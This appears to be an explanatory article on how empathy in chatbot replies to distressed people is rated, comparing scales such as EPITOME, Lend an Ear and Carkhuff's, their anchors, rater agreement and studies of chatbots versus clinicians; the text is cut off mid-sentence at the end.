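# Rating empathy in chatbot replies to distressed users: what five-point scales measure and how far raters agree

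## What an empathy rating is and how it is used

An empathy rating is a number, most often from 1 to 5, that a person or a language model gives to a piece of text for how well its wording recognises and responds to someone's feelings. Researchers use these ratings to compare chatbots with each other and with doctors and other human helpers. Some also use them in training to teach a model which replies to produce. Because the ratings assess only wording, they cannot establish whether the system that wrote a reply feels anything.

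Suppose someone writes to a chatbot one evening: "I've been covering this job for a year and they just gave it to my manager's friend. I feel like such an idiot for hoping." One chatbot answers, "I'm sorry to hear that. Ask for written feedback, update your CV and apply for similar roles this month." Another answers, "After a year of doing the work, of course this hurts, and it makes sense that you feel foolish for having hoped. Please go easy on yourself tonight. If it would help, we can talk it through, or plan what to say to your manager."

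A rater reads the message and one of the replies, then picks a number in answer to a question like "How empathetic is this reply?" For *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), 500 people from Prolific, an online pool of paid study participants, rated four to eight replies each. The 593 replies were to people seeking support, and were written by humans or by one of three language models. Raters saw the original post and then the reply, without knowing who or what had written the reply, and scored its appropriateness and empathy on five-point scales.

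Most raters would probably give the job-loss replies something like a 2 and a 5, but they might have quite different reasons, which the scores don't record. One may like that the second reply names the hurt, another that it offers to talk, and a third may simply be responding to its length, which is more than twice that of the first.

### Empathy in a text and empathy in a person

In psychology, "empathy" usually means a characteristic of a person, and it is usually measured with a questionnaire that people fill in about themselves. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a long-established example, has separate subscales for taking another's perspective, projecting oneself into imagined situations, concern for others, and one's own discomfort in emotional situations. *AI Empathy as a Human Disposition in Generative AI Interaction* presents a 42-item successor about the dispositions that people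 bring to their dealings with generative AI. It measures the human user, which is a different task from rating a chatbot's reply.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, rate empathic communication rather than empathy as a trait, because attributing the trait to a language model leads to what they call "a paradox of semantics". They define empathic communication as acknowledging and responding sensitively to a person's emotions, experiences and perspectives, with the goal of making that person feel understood. Replies can be rated on this whether a person or a language model wrote them.

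The scales still use some older terms for kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is recognising what another person feels. Affective empathy, also called emotional empathy, is sharing the feeling. Motivational empathy is caring about the other person's welfare and being ready to act on it. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* argues that AI will probably recognise emotions well but that it lacks the other two capacities, and concludes that an AI reply which seems to share an experience is untruthful, however eloquent.

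That argument concerns the machine, but a rater can still score how the text comes across. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, turned each of the three senses into a statement about whoever wrote a piece of relationship advice, and readers rated their agreement from 1 to 5. In the first of two experiments, with 641 participants, advice by GPT-4 scored higher than advice by people on the cognitive item (a mean of 4.08 against 3.56) and the motivational item (4.23 against 3.92), but there was no significant difference on the emotional item. The texts were not typical, because the experimenters had picked the ones that earlier readers found most human-sounding. If readers had been asked only how empathetic the advice was, their answers would have depended on which sense of the word each had in mind.

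The wording of those items also has a drawback. The cognitive one reads "The author seems to detect the emotional state of the advisee", so the rater has to guess at a mind behind the text, and the item partly returns to measuring the trait. Kumar and colleagues warn against this. Nobody can observe intentions in a transcript, so raters who are asked about them are likely to guess.

### Four things a reply can do

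Asking what the reply contains is safer. Four kinds of content come up often, and the second job-loss reply has all of them.

Acknowledgement is saying that one has noticed what the person feels or is going through ("this hurts"). Validation goes further and says that the feeling is understandable in the circumstances ("it makes sense that you feel foolish"). Concern expresses care for the person's welfare, as in the line about going easy on yourself. The last component is an offer of help, here to talk or to plan a conversation. The first reply has a stock phrase of sympathy and a good deal of advice. Researchers disagree on whether advice counts as help, among other questions about what the score should include.

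People often confuse acknowledgement with validation. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, give an example of each. "It sounds like you felt hurt and disappointed" acknowledges a feeling by naming it. "Given how that unfolded, it makes sense that you'd feel frustrated" validates the feeling by also calling it reasonable. Neither sentence assigns blame. A reply such as "your manager never respected you" does, which makes it endorsement, meaning agreement with the person's account of events or of who is to blame. Chi and colleagues score endorsement separately from validation.

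### Labels, anchors and two ways to be wrong

A label-only scale has a word or phrase at some or all of its points, such as "not empathetic" at 1 and "very empathetic" at 5, and raters use their own judgement for the rest. An anchored scale adds anchors, which are descriptions or example replies that show what each point means.

Chi and colleagues rate validation with an anchored rubric, which defines each score. Raters first answer yes or no to whether the reply refers to the person's emotional state at all. If it does, they score it from 1 to 4. A brief sympathetic phrase with no specific emotion word scores 1, and naming a particular emotion scores 2. A score of 3 requires saying that an obvious or stated emotion makes sense. A score of 4 requires identifying and validating an underlying emotion that the person has not named.

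By these rules, the second job-loss reply gets a 3 because it validates the user's feelings of hurt and foolishness but doesn't explore them further. The same reply could easily get full marks on a label-only scale. The first reply is harder to rate because it's unclear whether "I'm sorry to hear that" refers to an emotional state. One rater could decide that it doesn't and stop there, while another could decide that it does and give the reply a 1. Anchors make disagreements like this smaller and easier to locate, but they don't eliminate them.

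Disagreement between raters concerns reliability, which is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same replies give the same result. Validity is how far the score measures what it is said to measure. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, a rule could give a reply one point for every ten words, up to five points. Any two people who can count would agree perfectly, today and next month, and they would give the job-loss replies a 1 and a 4, which looks about right. But the rule measures length, so fifty words telling the person to stop moaning would get a 5. A score also can't be valid without some reliability, because if two raters' scores are unrelated, they can't both be measuring the reply's empathy.

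### How common the single question is

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, searched for every study up to November 2024 that had compared the empathy of chatbots built on large language models with that of human health workers, using questions from real patients. Fifteen qualified. Fourteen dated from 2024, and the other was the 2023 comparison by Ayers and colleagues of chatbot and physician replies on a public forum. The fifteen measured empathy like this:

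| What the raters did | Studies |
|---|---|
| Answered one question on a 1–5 scale | 8 |
| Gave separate 1–5 scores for cognitive and emotional empathy | 1 |
| Answered one question on a scale from 0 or 1 to 10 | 2 |
| Answered one question on a 1–6 scale, with 1 as the best mark | 1 |
| Filled in the ten-item CARE questionnaire | 1 |
| Counted statements of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion | 1 |
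| Ticked empathy as a reason for finding a draft useful | 1 |

CARE (Consultation and Relational Empathy) is the only validated instrument in the table, meaning that researchers have tested whether it measures what it is meant to. The other fourteen studies used custom or unvalidated tools.

The eight single questions measure different things. Armbruster and colleagues asked how "empathetic or friendly" a reply was. Guo and colleagues asked about compassion, from "very unsympathetic" to "very sympathetic". Wan and colleagues asked about consideration for the patient's perspective, from "detached tone" to "strongly connects". Another team had its raters give a single mark for respect, communication, compassion and emotional connection together. A 4 in one of these studies therefore does not mean the same as a 4 in another. Only three of the fifteen studies reported any test of reliability,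 so for the other twelve a reader can't tell whether a second group of raters would have given similar scores.

In all fifteen studies, every rater was an observer rather than the person who had asked the question. The raters included doctors, medical students, laypeople and "patient proxies", who stand in for the patient. Howcroft and colleagues count the reliance on observers among the main limitations, because earlier research has found that health workers and patients rate empathy differently.

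The review could pool data from thirteen of the studies, and in these the chatbots scored 0.87 standard deviations higher for empathy than human practitioners (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). This figure is the gap between the two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, so results from 1–5 and 1–10 scales can be compared. A gap of this size means a 73% chance that a chatbot's reply would seem more empathic than a practitioner's.

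The difference is large on average, but it varied widely between studies. I², the share of the variation between studies that reflects real differences in their results rather than chance, was 97%. Results ranged from dermatologists scoring 0.99 standard deviations above ChatGPT-3.5 to ChatGPT-4 scoring 2.08 above the staff who answer patient complaints. The one study with a validated questionnaire found the smallest advantage for a chatbot, 0.15. The gap may be smaller when measured with better instruments, but that study is weak evidence because it used only four patient emails and an older model.

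Length may also have affected the ratings here. When Soroudi and colleagues compared full and brief ChatGPT replies with those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues, the brief replies showed no significant advantage over the human ones. The raters may have been partly scoring length, as in the ten-words-a-point rule, or longer replies may have more room for acknowledgement and validation. A single rating cannot distinguish between these explanations.

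It is unclear how far these findings apply to someone in distress. The pooled results cover only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, and most of the questions were about medical topics such as skin conditions, thyroid disease and blood tests. Only one of the fifteen studies, by Yonatan-Leus and Brukner, used requests for mental health support. In that study, a psychology undergraduate and a psychologist intern rated GPT-4's empathy 0.97 standard deviations higher than that of licensed professionals.

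There is similar evidence from outside medicine. In the first experiment of *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, 54 participants gave AI replies a mean compassion score of 4.08, against 3.50 for selected human replies. The gap was 0.85 points when the person had described a bad experience and 0.32 when they had described a good one. Observers may well see a larger advantage for AI, then, in replies to distressed messages.

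### Why the number matters now

Many people now turn to chatbots for help with their troubles. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users with severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27% of US adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with language models, and a third of those consider the bot a friend. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*, asked a nationally representative sample aged 12 to 21 whether they had sought advice from generative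 AI when sad, angry or nervous, and more than one in eight had. These surveys asked different questions of different populations, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

Researchers have moved from using the scores to describe models to using them to shape models. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score models' replies to counselling questions and compared versions of the same model by mean score. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, started at 3.47. Further training on ordinary chat conversations lowered its score to 3.25, while training on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to sound warm raised it to 4.28.

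They also included empathy in the reward, alongside length and response quality, for reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model to score higher. A flaw in the rating then distorts training as well as comparisons. If the score favours long replies, or replies that take the user's side, the model learns to write them.

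## Deciding what the score should cover

Anyone who writes an empathy scale first has to decide which kinds of content will raise the score, lower it or make no difference. Existing frameworks agree that a reply should show some understanding of what the person feels, but they differ on much else. A supporter who mentions a similar experience of their own can get full marks on one scale and lose marks on another. Researchers disagree even more about advice, which some treat as a form of empathy and others as a failure of it.

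### Three frameworks

Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, designed EPITOME for the short replies that people post to each other on mental health forums. Raters give each reply 0 (none), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) for three kinds of content. Emotional reactions express the supporter's warmth, compassion or concern. Interpretations show an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences. Explorations are questions about feelings and experiences that the person hasn't described. These examples all answer the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack":

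| Content | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

The strong examples name a feeling, while the weak ones leave it vague. Each reply gets three marks from 0 to 2, for a total of 0 to 6. Eight crowdworkers trained by phone rated 10,143 replies from Reddit and TalkLife, a peer-support network. For interpretations, they rated 2,672 replies as strong and only 293 as weak, the middle mark, so that part of the scale worked almost like a yes-or-no question.

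The Lend an Ear framework has six questions about a whole conversation, which raters answer from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). Three are about desirable behaviours: validating the other person's emotions, asking questions that encourage them to say more, and paraphrasing to show understanding. The other three are about undesirable behaviours: giving unsolicited advice, shifting the focus to oneself, and dismissing the person's emotions. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, used the questions to score 968 people who were comforting a language model that played someone in trouble. They subtracted the total for the undesirable behaviours from the total for the desirable ones, so scores could range from −12 to 12.

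Perceived Empathy has nine questions on a seven-point scale. Six ask how much a reply would make the reader feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. The others cover emotional support, practical support and the writer's effort. Most of the questions therefore require raters to predict how the reader would feel, whereas EPITOME and Lend an Ear ask them to judge the words of the reply.

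The predictions also overlap. In their earlier comparison of raters, Kumar and colleagues had three communication experts answer the nine questions for 50 replies. Eight of the questions had variance inflation factors above 10, meaning an expert's answers to the other questions predicted more than 90% of the variation in each. Nine scores this closely related carry much less information than nine independent scores would.

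Set side by side, the frameworks treat the same content like this:

| Content of the reply | EPITOME | Lend an Ear | Perceived Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Raises the score | Raises the score | "Understood", "seen" |
| Concern | Raises the score | No question | "Cared for", emotional support |
| Validation | No separate mark | Raises the score | "Validated", "affirmed", "accepted" |
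| Advice | Earns nothing | Lowers the score if unsolicited | Practical support |
| Offer of direct help | No separate mark | No question | Practical support |
| Question about feelings | Raises the score | Raises the score | No question |
| Supporter's similar experience | Can earn full marks for interpretation | Lowers the score if it shifts the focus | No question |
| Dismissal of feelings | Earns nothing | Lowers the score | No question |

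Of the two replies to the person who lost a job to the manager's friend, the one that mostly gives career advice gets one point on EPITOME, perhaps two, for "I'm sorry to hear that". The longer, warmer reply gets 2 for naming the hurt and foolishness, 1 for the concern in "go easy on yourself" and 0 for exploration, because it contains no question about the person's feelings. Its total of 3 out of 6 seems low.

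On Lend an Ear, the warmer reply might get 5 for validation, 4 for understanding and 2 for encouraging elaboration, minus 2 for a little advice and 1 for each of the other two faults, for a total of 7. The advice-heavy reply might get 1 for each desirable behaviour, minus 5 for advice and 1 for each of the other two faults, for a total of −4. The gap between the replies is much wider than on EPITOME, largely because Lend an Ear deducts marks for advice, which EPITOME does not score. An EPITOME score of 0 is also hard to interpret, because an abusive reply and a reply of pure advice both get it.

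### Acknowledgement, concern and validation

A finer classification helps to separate the components. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva and colleagues sorted the content of supportive replies into ten "tactics": emotional expression, empowerment, validation, information, paraphrasing, reappraisal, self-disclosure, advice, assistance and questioning. Their coders marked the exact phrase expressing each tactic and gave each phrase only one label.

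Acknowledgement has to draw on something in the person's message, as in "It sounds as if you feel let down after covering that job for a year." "I understand how you feel" doesn't count, because the writer claims to understand without showing it and could send the same sentence to anyone. All three frameworks include acknowledgement in some form, and in the ten-tactic classification it comes under paraphrasing.

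Raters can disagree about which parts of a reply show understanding. Kumar and colleagues describe a reply to a lonely person that included the phrases "Being alone is difficult" and "I reconnected with an old friend". Experts saw weak understanding in the first phrase, while a crowdworker gave full marks, citing the second. The crowdworker's rating had some basis, since EPITOME allows a supporter to show understanding by describing a similar experience, such as having anxiety attacks too. This conflict matters less for chatbots, which have no such experiences to describe. Gueorguieva and colleagues found no self-disclosure in any of 303 replies by language models, compared with 17% of replies by people with degrees in psychology or related fields.

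"I'm worried about how hard you're being on yourself" expresses concern. The frameworks disagree about "Everything will be fine," which looks similar. Sharma and colleagues classify it as a weak emotional reaction. Gueorguieva and colleagues treat "Everything will be okay" as reappraisal, an attempt to change how the person sees the situation. The five-level scale in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) places "toxic positivity" at level 2, and a strict rater could well apply that description here. Lend an Ear has no question about concern, so "I feel really sad for you" earns no marks there, although EPITOME uses it as the example of a strong emotional reaction.

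Chi and colleagues count a statement as validation only if it is about the person's feelings, as in "It makes sense that you feel foolish for having hoped", and not about the facts, who was right or the person's worth. "You deserve better" therefore does not count, and the ten-tactic classification lists it as empowerment. "You deserved that job" is endorsement. Lend an Ear and Perceived Empathy both include validation. EPITOME does not score it separately, so "of course this hurts" gets credit for identifying the hurt but nothing extra for calling it natural.

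Acknowledgement and validation often appear in the same sentence. In "It's understandable that you're feeling overwhelmed right now", Gueorguieva and colleagues code the first three words as validation and the description of the feeling as paraphrasing. This is workable, but the distinction can be very fine. Their codebook classes "You must be terrified" as paraphrasing and "That must feel really frustrating" as partly validation, and most raters would miss the difference without training.

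Remarks about how common a problem is can also be either validating or dismissive. "People often feel this way" is validation in the ten-tactic codebook. Yet the experts who worked with Kumar and colleagues read "Yea, we all wish things were different" as dismissive, because it turned one person's bad experience into something that happens to everybody. Of four crowdworkers, one agreed with the experts and the others variously saw validation, understanding and encouragement to elaborate. A useful test may be whether the remark treats the feeling as common, which leaves the person room to feel it, or the misfortune, which can sound like a request to stop talking.

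### The dispute over help

Gueorguieva and colleagues use "assistance" for offers that involve the writer's own effort or resources and "advice" for suggestions about what the person could do. "I can help you plan what to say to your manager" is an offer of help. "I wish I could help" sounds similar, but they classify it as an emotional expression. A chatbot can't give practical help such as a ride home, so it mostly offers more conversation or help with a task.

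The main disagreement is over how to score advice. Sharma and colleagues give no empathy marks to a reply that only says "Try talking to friends", and they note that older scales do the same. Lend an Ear, by Kumar and colleagues, goes further and subtracts marks when the supporter gives advice without asking whether the person wants it. The paper bases this penalty on earlier research in which unsolicited advice made people less likely to feel heard.

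Their own experiment offers some support. Participants who got personalised feedback from an AI coach gave 0.57 standard deviations less unsolicited advice than an uncoached group, and independent raters tended to find conversations with better Lend an Ear scores more empathic. But the coached participants also validated more, asked more questions and dismissed fewer emotions, so the experiment can't show how much the reduction in advice contributed.

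Other researchers count practical help as part of empathy. *Empathy on Demand* (2026), which is about support for people facing verbal harassment, lists three features of empathic listening: perspective-taking, emotional validation and "action orientation". The last covers coping support and suggestions for protecting the person's well-being. The setting may matter here, since someone being harassed may need to know how to make it stop. Gueorguieva and colleagues also link advice and assistance to empathic concern, reasoning that concern leads people to help.

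Users seem divided over whether an empathetic reply should offer solutions. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 people in the United States who had experienced empathy from a chatbot. Interviewees described five components of empathy: understanding, resonating with the person's emotions, caring, expressing and helping, which included actionable advice and, where appropriate, challenging the user's opinions. One participant saw empathy in a chatbot's "clear, precise answers and directions" about a situation that made them anxious. But some interviewees also valued a chatbot that held back from immediate solutions, and one wanted it to "just be there to kind of listen". The interviews can't establish how common each view is, especially as the researchers recruited only people who already found chatbots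 empathic.

These positions conflict less than they appear to. Lend an Ear penalises only unsolicited advice, and the person who welcomed clear directions may well have asked for them. A rater who sees the user's message can usually tell whether it contains a request. The job-loss message doesn't, so five instructions about CVs would be a poor start. The same instructions could be right after the user asks "What should I do now?"

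A well-placed challenge is harder to include in an empathy score. Suppose the chatbot gently asked whether the new manager's friend might have had relevant experience. An EPITOME rater would probably give the question no credit, and a Lend an Ear rater could mark it as dismissive, even if the user later found it the most helpful part of the conversation.

Perceived Empathy avoids part of the problem by scoring practical support separately, so a researcher can leave it out of the empathy result. However, its question on practical support combines advice with offers of direct help. Two questions would be better, because language models give a lot of advice and rarely offer direct help.

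### What moves ratings in practice

Raters may respond to something other than what the designer wants the score to cover. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, studied this using 65 of the patient questions from the 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues. Each question came with a ChatGPT reply and a physician's reply from Reddit. Eleven trained undergraduates coded the replies without knowing who had written them. They rated 13 verbal elements on a three-point scale, from not present to very present. Five or six of them coded each reply, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

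1,454 online participants each read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated "the empathy or bedside manner provided" from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.25 and the physicians' 2.60. Participants also saw a label naming the supposed author, and this label affected their ratings.

The coders found large differences between the two sets of replies. In this selection, *d* is the average difference within a pair of replies divided by the standard deviation of those differences:

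| Element | ChatGPT (mean, 1–3) | Physicians (mean, 1–3) | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeming hurried or rushed | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
| Personalised or active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encouraging follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Validation or concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
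| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 | −0.32 |

Validation, which the coders marked together with concern, differed only half as much as active listening. The biggest difference was in seeming rushed, which isn't one of the four components and probably depends partly on length. These differences don't show what raised the empathy ratings, because ChatGPT's replies also contained far more biomedical information, which few people would call empathic.

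Ruben and colleagues combined related elements of the replies into composites and used these to predict participants' ratings. For physicians' replies, three composites explained 62% of the variance in ratings. One, which they called relationship-oriented, combined validation, reassurance, active listening, praise, non-judgemental language, emotional information and not seeming rushed. It predicted higher ratings, as did a composite of clear structure and encouragement to follow up. For ChatGPT's replies, four composites explained only 22% of the variance. The significant predictors were a similar relationship-oriented composite and one that combined collaborative language with not seeming rushed.

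Wording must account for more of perceived empathy than the 22% explained by the 13 codes, because participants had little to go on besides the wording and the author label. The other 78% must include wording that the codes missed, any effect of the label, and differences between the participants, only about 11 of whom rated each reply.

Random differences between participants can't easily explain the gap between 22% and 62%, because similar numbers of people rated each physician's reply and each ChatGPT reply. Similarity among ChatGPT's replies on the coded features doesn't easily explain it either. They were more uniform than the physicians' replies in not seeming rushed, but they varied more in validation, with a standard deviation of 0.81 against 0.45, and their empathy ratings varied about as much.

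The samples are small, so both figures are rough, but the gap is probably real. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval is roughly 6% to 38% for ChatGPT and 49% to 75% for physicians. ChatGPT's validating sentences may often have been stock phrases, which the coders counted but the participants gave little weight.

Converting the percentages to correlations gives about 0.79 between the best weighted combination of these composites and people's ratings of the physicians' replies, but only 0.47 for their ratings of ChatGPT's. A checklist that works well on human replies may therefore work much less well on a chatbot's. Ruben and colleagues left out replies that asked for more information, so their study can't show whether asking questions makes a reply seem more empathic.

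### Would a checklist reward the template?

Stock phrasing is part of a wider pattern of repetition in model replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues coded each reply as a string of letters, one per tactic, and searched the strings for common sequences. Most model replies followed a single template. It began with an optional expression of emotion, alternated paraphrasing with validation, and then moved to advice and information, with more paraphrasing mixed in. More validation, encouragement or reframing often followed before the next round of advice.

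This template matched 83% to 90% of replies from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, but 40% of replies from people with degrees in psychology or related fields. In a second test on 1,000 other Reddit posts, it matched 60% to 83% of replies from newer models in the same families and 6% of popular human comments. When it matched a model's reply, it covered 81% to 92% of the sequence on average. The models had a 150-word limit, no personas and no memory of the user, and all six are now old, so current chatbots may vary more in ordinary use.

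People liked the templated replies. The three models in the first test had mean empathy ratings between 4.14 and 4.20, against 3.71 for the human writers. High ratings for the template may therefore be right, but the scale may not distinguish one model reply from another. In that test, at least 97% of the models' replies included paraphrasing and at least 90% included validation, so yes-or-no questions about acknowledgement and validation would be answered yes for nearly every model reply.

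The template's score would then depend largely on whether advice counts as help. Advice appeared in at least 89% of these replies, and offers of assistance in at most 11%. On a four-component checklist, the template gets close to full marks if advice counts, but usually misses one component if only offers do. On Lend an Ear, it would lose marks for unsolicited advice and gain few for encouraging elaboration, since no more than 11% of the models' replies asked a question.

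A checklist for single replies also can't detect repetition across a conversation. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, calculated the probability that a tactic in one turn would reappear in the next. The probability was between 0.50 and 0.56 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and 0.27 for people in Lend an Ear conversations. Users were somewhat less willing to return to a chatbot that repeated its tactics more often (a correlation of −0.29).

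Zhan and colleagues then trained two small models with a reward for both empathy and changing tactics. The models' combined Lend an Ear scores rose by an average of 25%, and repetition in the larger model fell by 26%. A model can evidently vary its tactics and still score high on empathy, but a designer who cares about variety has to measure it separately.

Raising a checklist score doesn't guarantee that people will notice an improvement. *What Makes an LLM Response Read as Empathic?* scored replies on specificity, emotional reflection, affective word choice and diversity. Reflection, which meant explicitly acknowledging and mirroring feelings, was the weak point. The combined score rose after training to improve reflection, but human raters showed no reliable preference for the new replies.

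### One judgement, a count or separate scores

In the simplest design, raters give each reply one overall score. They can consider anything in the reply, including whatever the 13 codes missed, but they must settle conflicts between components in their heads. In *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, level 4 requires identifying and validating the main emotion, and level 2 includes putting factual advice ahead of acknowledgement. A reply that gives four lines of advice and then validates the feeling precisely in its last line arguably fits both levels, and the final score won't show how the rater resolved the conflict.

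Counting components is more transparent. The designer can ask a yes-or-no question about whether each of the four components is present, then add one point for each yes to a starting score of 1, which gives a scale from 1 to 5. But this reply would get a 5 in answer to almost any sad message: "That sounds hard. It makes sense to feel that way. I'm worried about you. I'm here if you want to talk." Rating the strength of each component, as EPITOME does, helps because a high rating usually requires a more specific reply.

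A total score doesn't show which components produced it. On TalkLife, Sharma and colleagues found that replies with strong explorations got 44% fewer likes from the person seeking support than replies with none, but 47% more responses. Strong emotional reactions and interpretations were associated with more likes. Two replies with the same EPITOME total can therefore be received quite differently.

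Adding components also means choosing weights, even if they are equal. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model writes a new rubric for each turn and weights cognitive, affective and "proactive" empathy according to what the person seems to need. This could account for whether someone wants to be heard or wants a plan, but scores from different turns no longer mean the same thing.

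Separate scores take raters more time, and they may overlap, as the Perceived Empathy questions do. But they preserve detail that a single score would lose, and anyone who later needs one number can combine them using stated weights and check whether different weights change the result.

For replies to distressed people, separate scores are probably worth the extra work. A team would score acknowledgement, concern and validation individually, and would record offers of help, advice, and whether the person had asked for advice as separate items. An overall rating is still useful as a check, because the coded content explained little of the variation in ChatGPT's ratings. A team that can ask only one question should at least tell its raters how to treat advice.

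## Writing the five levels and their example replies

Once a team has decided what its score covers, it has to show raters what a reply at each level looks like. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "My mother died three weeks ago and I keep crying at work. I feel pathetic." The chatbot answers, "I'm so sorry. That sounds incredibly hard, and it's okay to cry." This reply is kind but fairly general, and sensible raters could give it a 2, a 3 or a 4. The scale's format determines how much it helps them choose.

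### Labels, descriptions and examples

A scale that only labels its levels gives raters almost no help. A rater tired of gushing chatbots might call this reply "slightly empathetic", while one used to curt emails might call it "very empathetic", and neither would be misusing the scale. When Shi and colleagues had people rate replies from 1 to 5, raters differed in how high they scored and in how much of the scale they used, but they tended to agree on which of two replies to the same question was more empathetic. Labels may therefore be good enough for ranking two chatbots if the same people rate both, but they are a poor basis for setting a pass mark or comparing scores from different studies.

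The next step up is to describe each level, as Shi and colleagues did in the prompt that they gave to GPT-4o for scoring counselling replies. Chi and colleagues also supply an example reply for each level of the validation rubric introduced earlier. A "no" to its opening yes-or-no question, the gate, counts as 0, so both scales have five steps:

| Step | Described levels (1–5) | Gate, then levels with examples (0–4) |
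|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1: "ignores emotion, blunt, detached, or invalidating" | 0: no reference to the person's emotional state |
| Second | 2: "minimal caring language, generic sympathy, weak validation" | 1: a brief sympathetic phrase, or a response that misreads or invalidates the feeling. "You're probably overreacting a bit, it's not that big a deal." |
| Third | 3: "clear acknowledgment and some support, but somewhat generic or surface-level" | 2: names or paraphrases an emotion. "It sounds like you felt hurt and disappointed." |
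| Fourth | 4: "warm, validating, and responsive to the emotional need" | 3: treats a stated or obvious emotion as making sense. "Given how that unfolded, it makes sense that you'd feel frustrated." |
| Highest | 5: "highly compassionate, validating, nuanced, and emotionally precise" | 4: validates an underlying emotion or fear that the person hasn't named. "...it sounds like there is a deeper feeling of betrayal here too" |

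With the described levels, a rater can quickly rule out 1 and 5 for "it's okay to cry". Choosing among 2, 3 and 4 is harder because the key words in the descriptions are also matters of degree. "Generic" sympathy belongs at 2 and "somewhat generic" support at 3, while the reply is arguably validating, which points to 4.

Shi and colleagues tried five versions of the prompt and kept the one that brought GPT-4o's scores closest to human ratings. Its weighted kappa was 0.764, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A model's scores can therefore come close to the average human score with this wording, but two people might still interpret the wording differently.

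On the gated scale, the reply clearly passes the gate. "That sounds incredibly hard" contains no specific emotion word, so it scores a 1 by itself. "It's okay to cry" accepts the person's reaction, which is close to a 3. The rater is torn between 1 and 3, with no reason to choose 2, but can at least see why. The level 3 example names the feeling and connects it to what happened, and this reply does neither.

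Chi and colleagues also have rules for such cases. Raters score the highest level that any part of the reply clearly reaches. If they are torn between adjacent levels, they choose the one that the wording matches more fully, rather than the lower one out of caution. Most raters who followed these rules would probably give a 3. The model judges in that study also had to write one sentence of evidence before giving a score. Human raters could usefully do the same, so that a colleague who disagrees can see which words they relied on.

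The yes-or-no gate also lets researchers report the share of replies that contain any validation, which is easier to interpret than an average strength of 1.7. Some agreement statistics become unstable when a behaviour is rare, so a yes-or-no question is safer. Researchers can also tell whether two raters disagreed about whether a behaviour was present or only about how strong it was.

### Older scales from counselling

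Psychologists were writing scales like these long before chatbots. The best known is often called Carkhuff's scale, after Robert Carkhuff, who wrote it with Bernard Berenson and Alfred Southworth in 1964. It condenses an earlier scale by Charles Truax from nine stages to five levels to reduce ambiguity. *The relationship between vocational orientation and interpersonal functioning* (Piaget, 1966) reprints the five-level scale.

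A second five-point scale is for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people to find their own reasons for changing a habit such as heavy drinking. It comes from Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*. In paraphrase, the levels of the two scales are:

| Level | Carkhuff's scale | Motivational interviewing |
|---|---|---|
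| 1 | Seems unaware of even the most obvious surface feelings | Gives little or no attention to the client's perspective |
| 2 | Responds to surface feelings only now and then, and may assume feelings that aren't there | Makes sporadic efforts to explore the client's perspective, and may get it wrong |
| 3 | Almost always responds to surface feelings, with minimal understanding, but misses deeper ones | Actively tries to understand, with modest success |
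| 4 | Almost always understands surface feelings, and sometimes deeper ones | Understands accurately, but mostly what the client has said outright |
| 5 | Almost always understands surface and deeper feelings accurately | Understands what the client means but has not yet said |

Both scales give raters a more definite starting point at level 3 than a label such as "moderately empathetic" would. On Carkhuff's scale, 3 is the lowest level at which a response helps. A later version by MacDonald, in *Carkhuff and Truax Empathy Scales*, labels level 3 "interchangeable", meaning that the helper gives back what the caller expressed. A level 2 response loses or distorts some of it, for example by calling hurt "anger" or adding "a little bit". Counsellor trainers still use this standard. The UNC School of Education's *Basic Counseling Skills Rubric* defines a proficient reflection of feeling as "a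 level 3.0 Carkhuff response". In motivational interviewing, raters start from a default of 3 and move up or down as the evidence requires.

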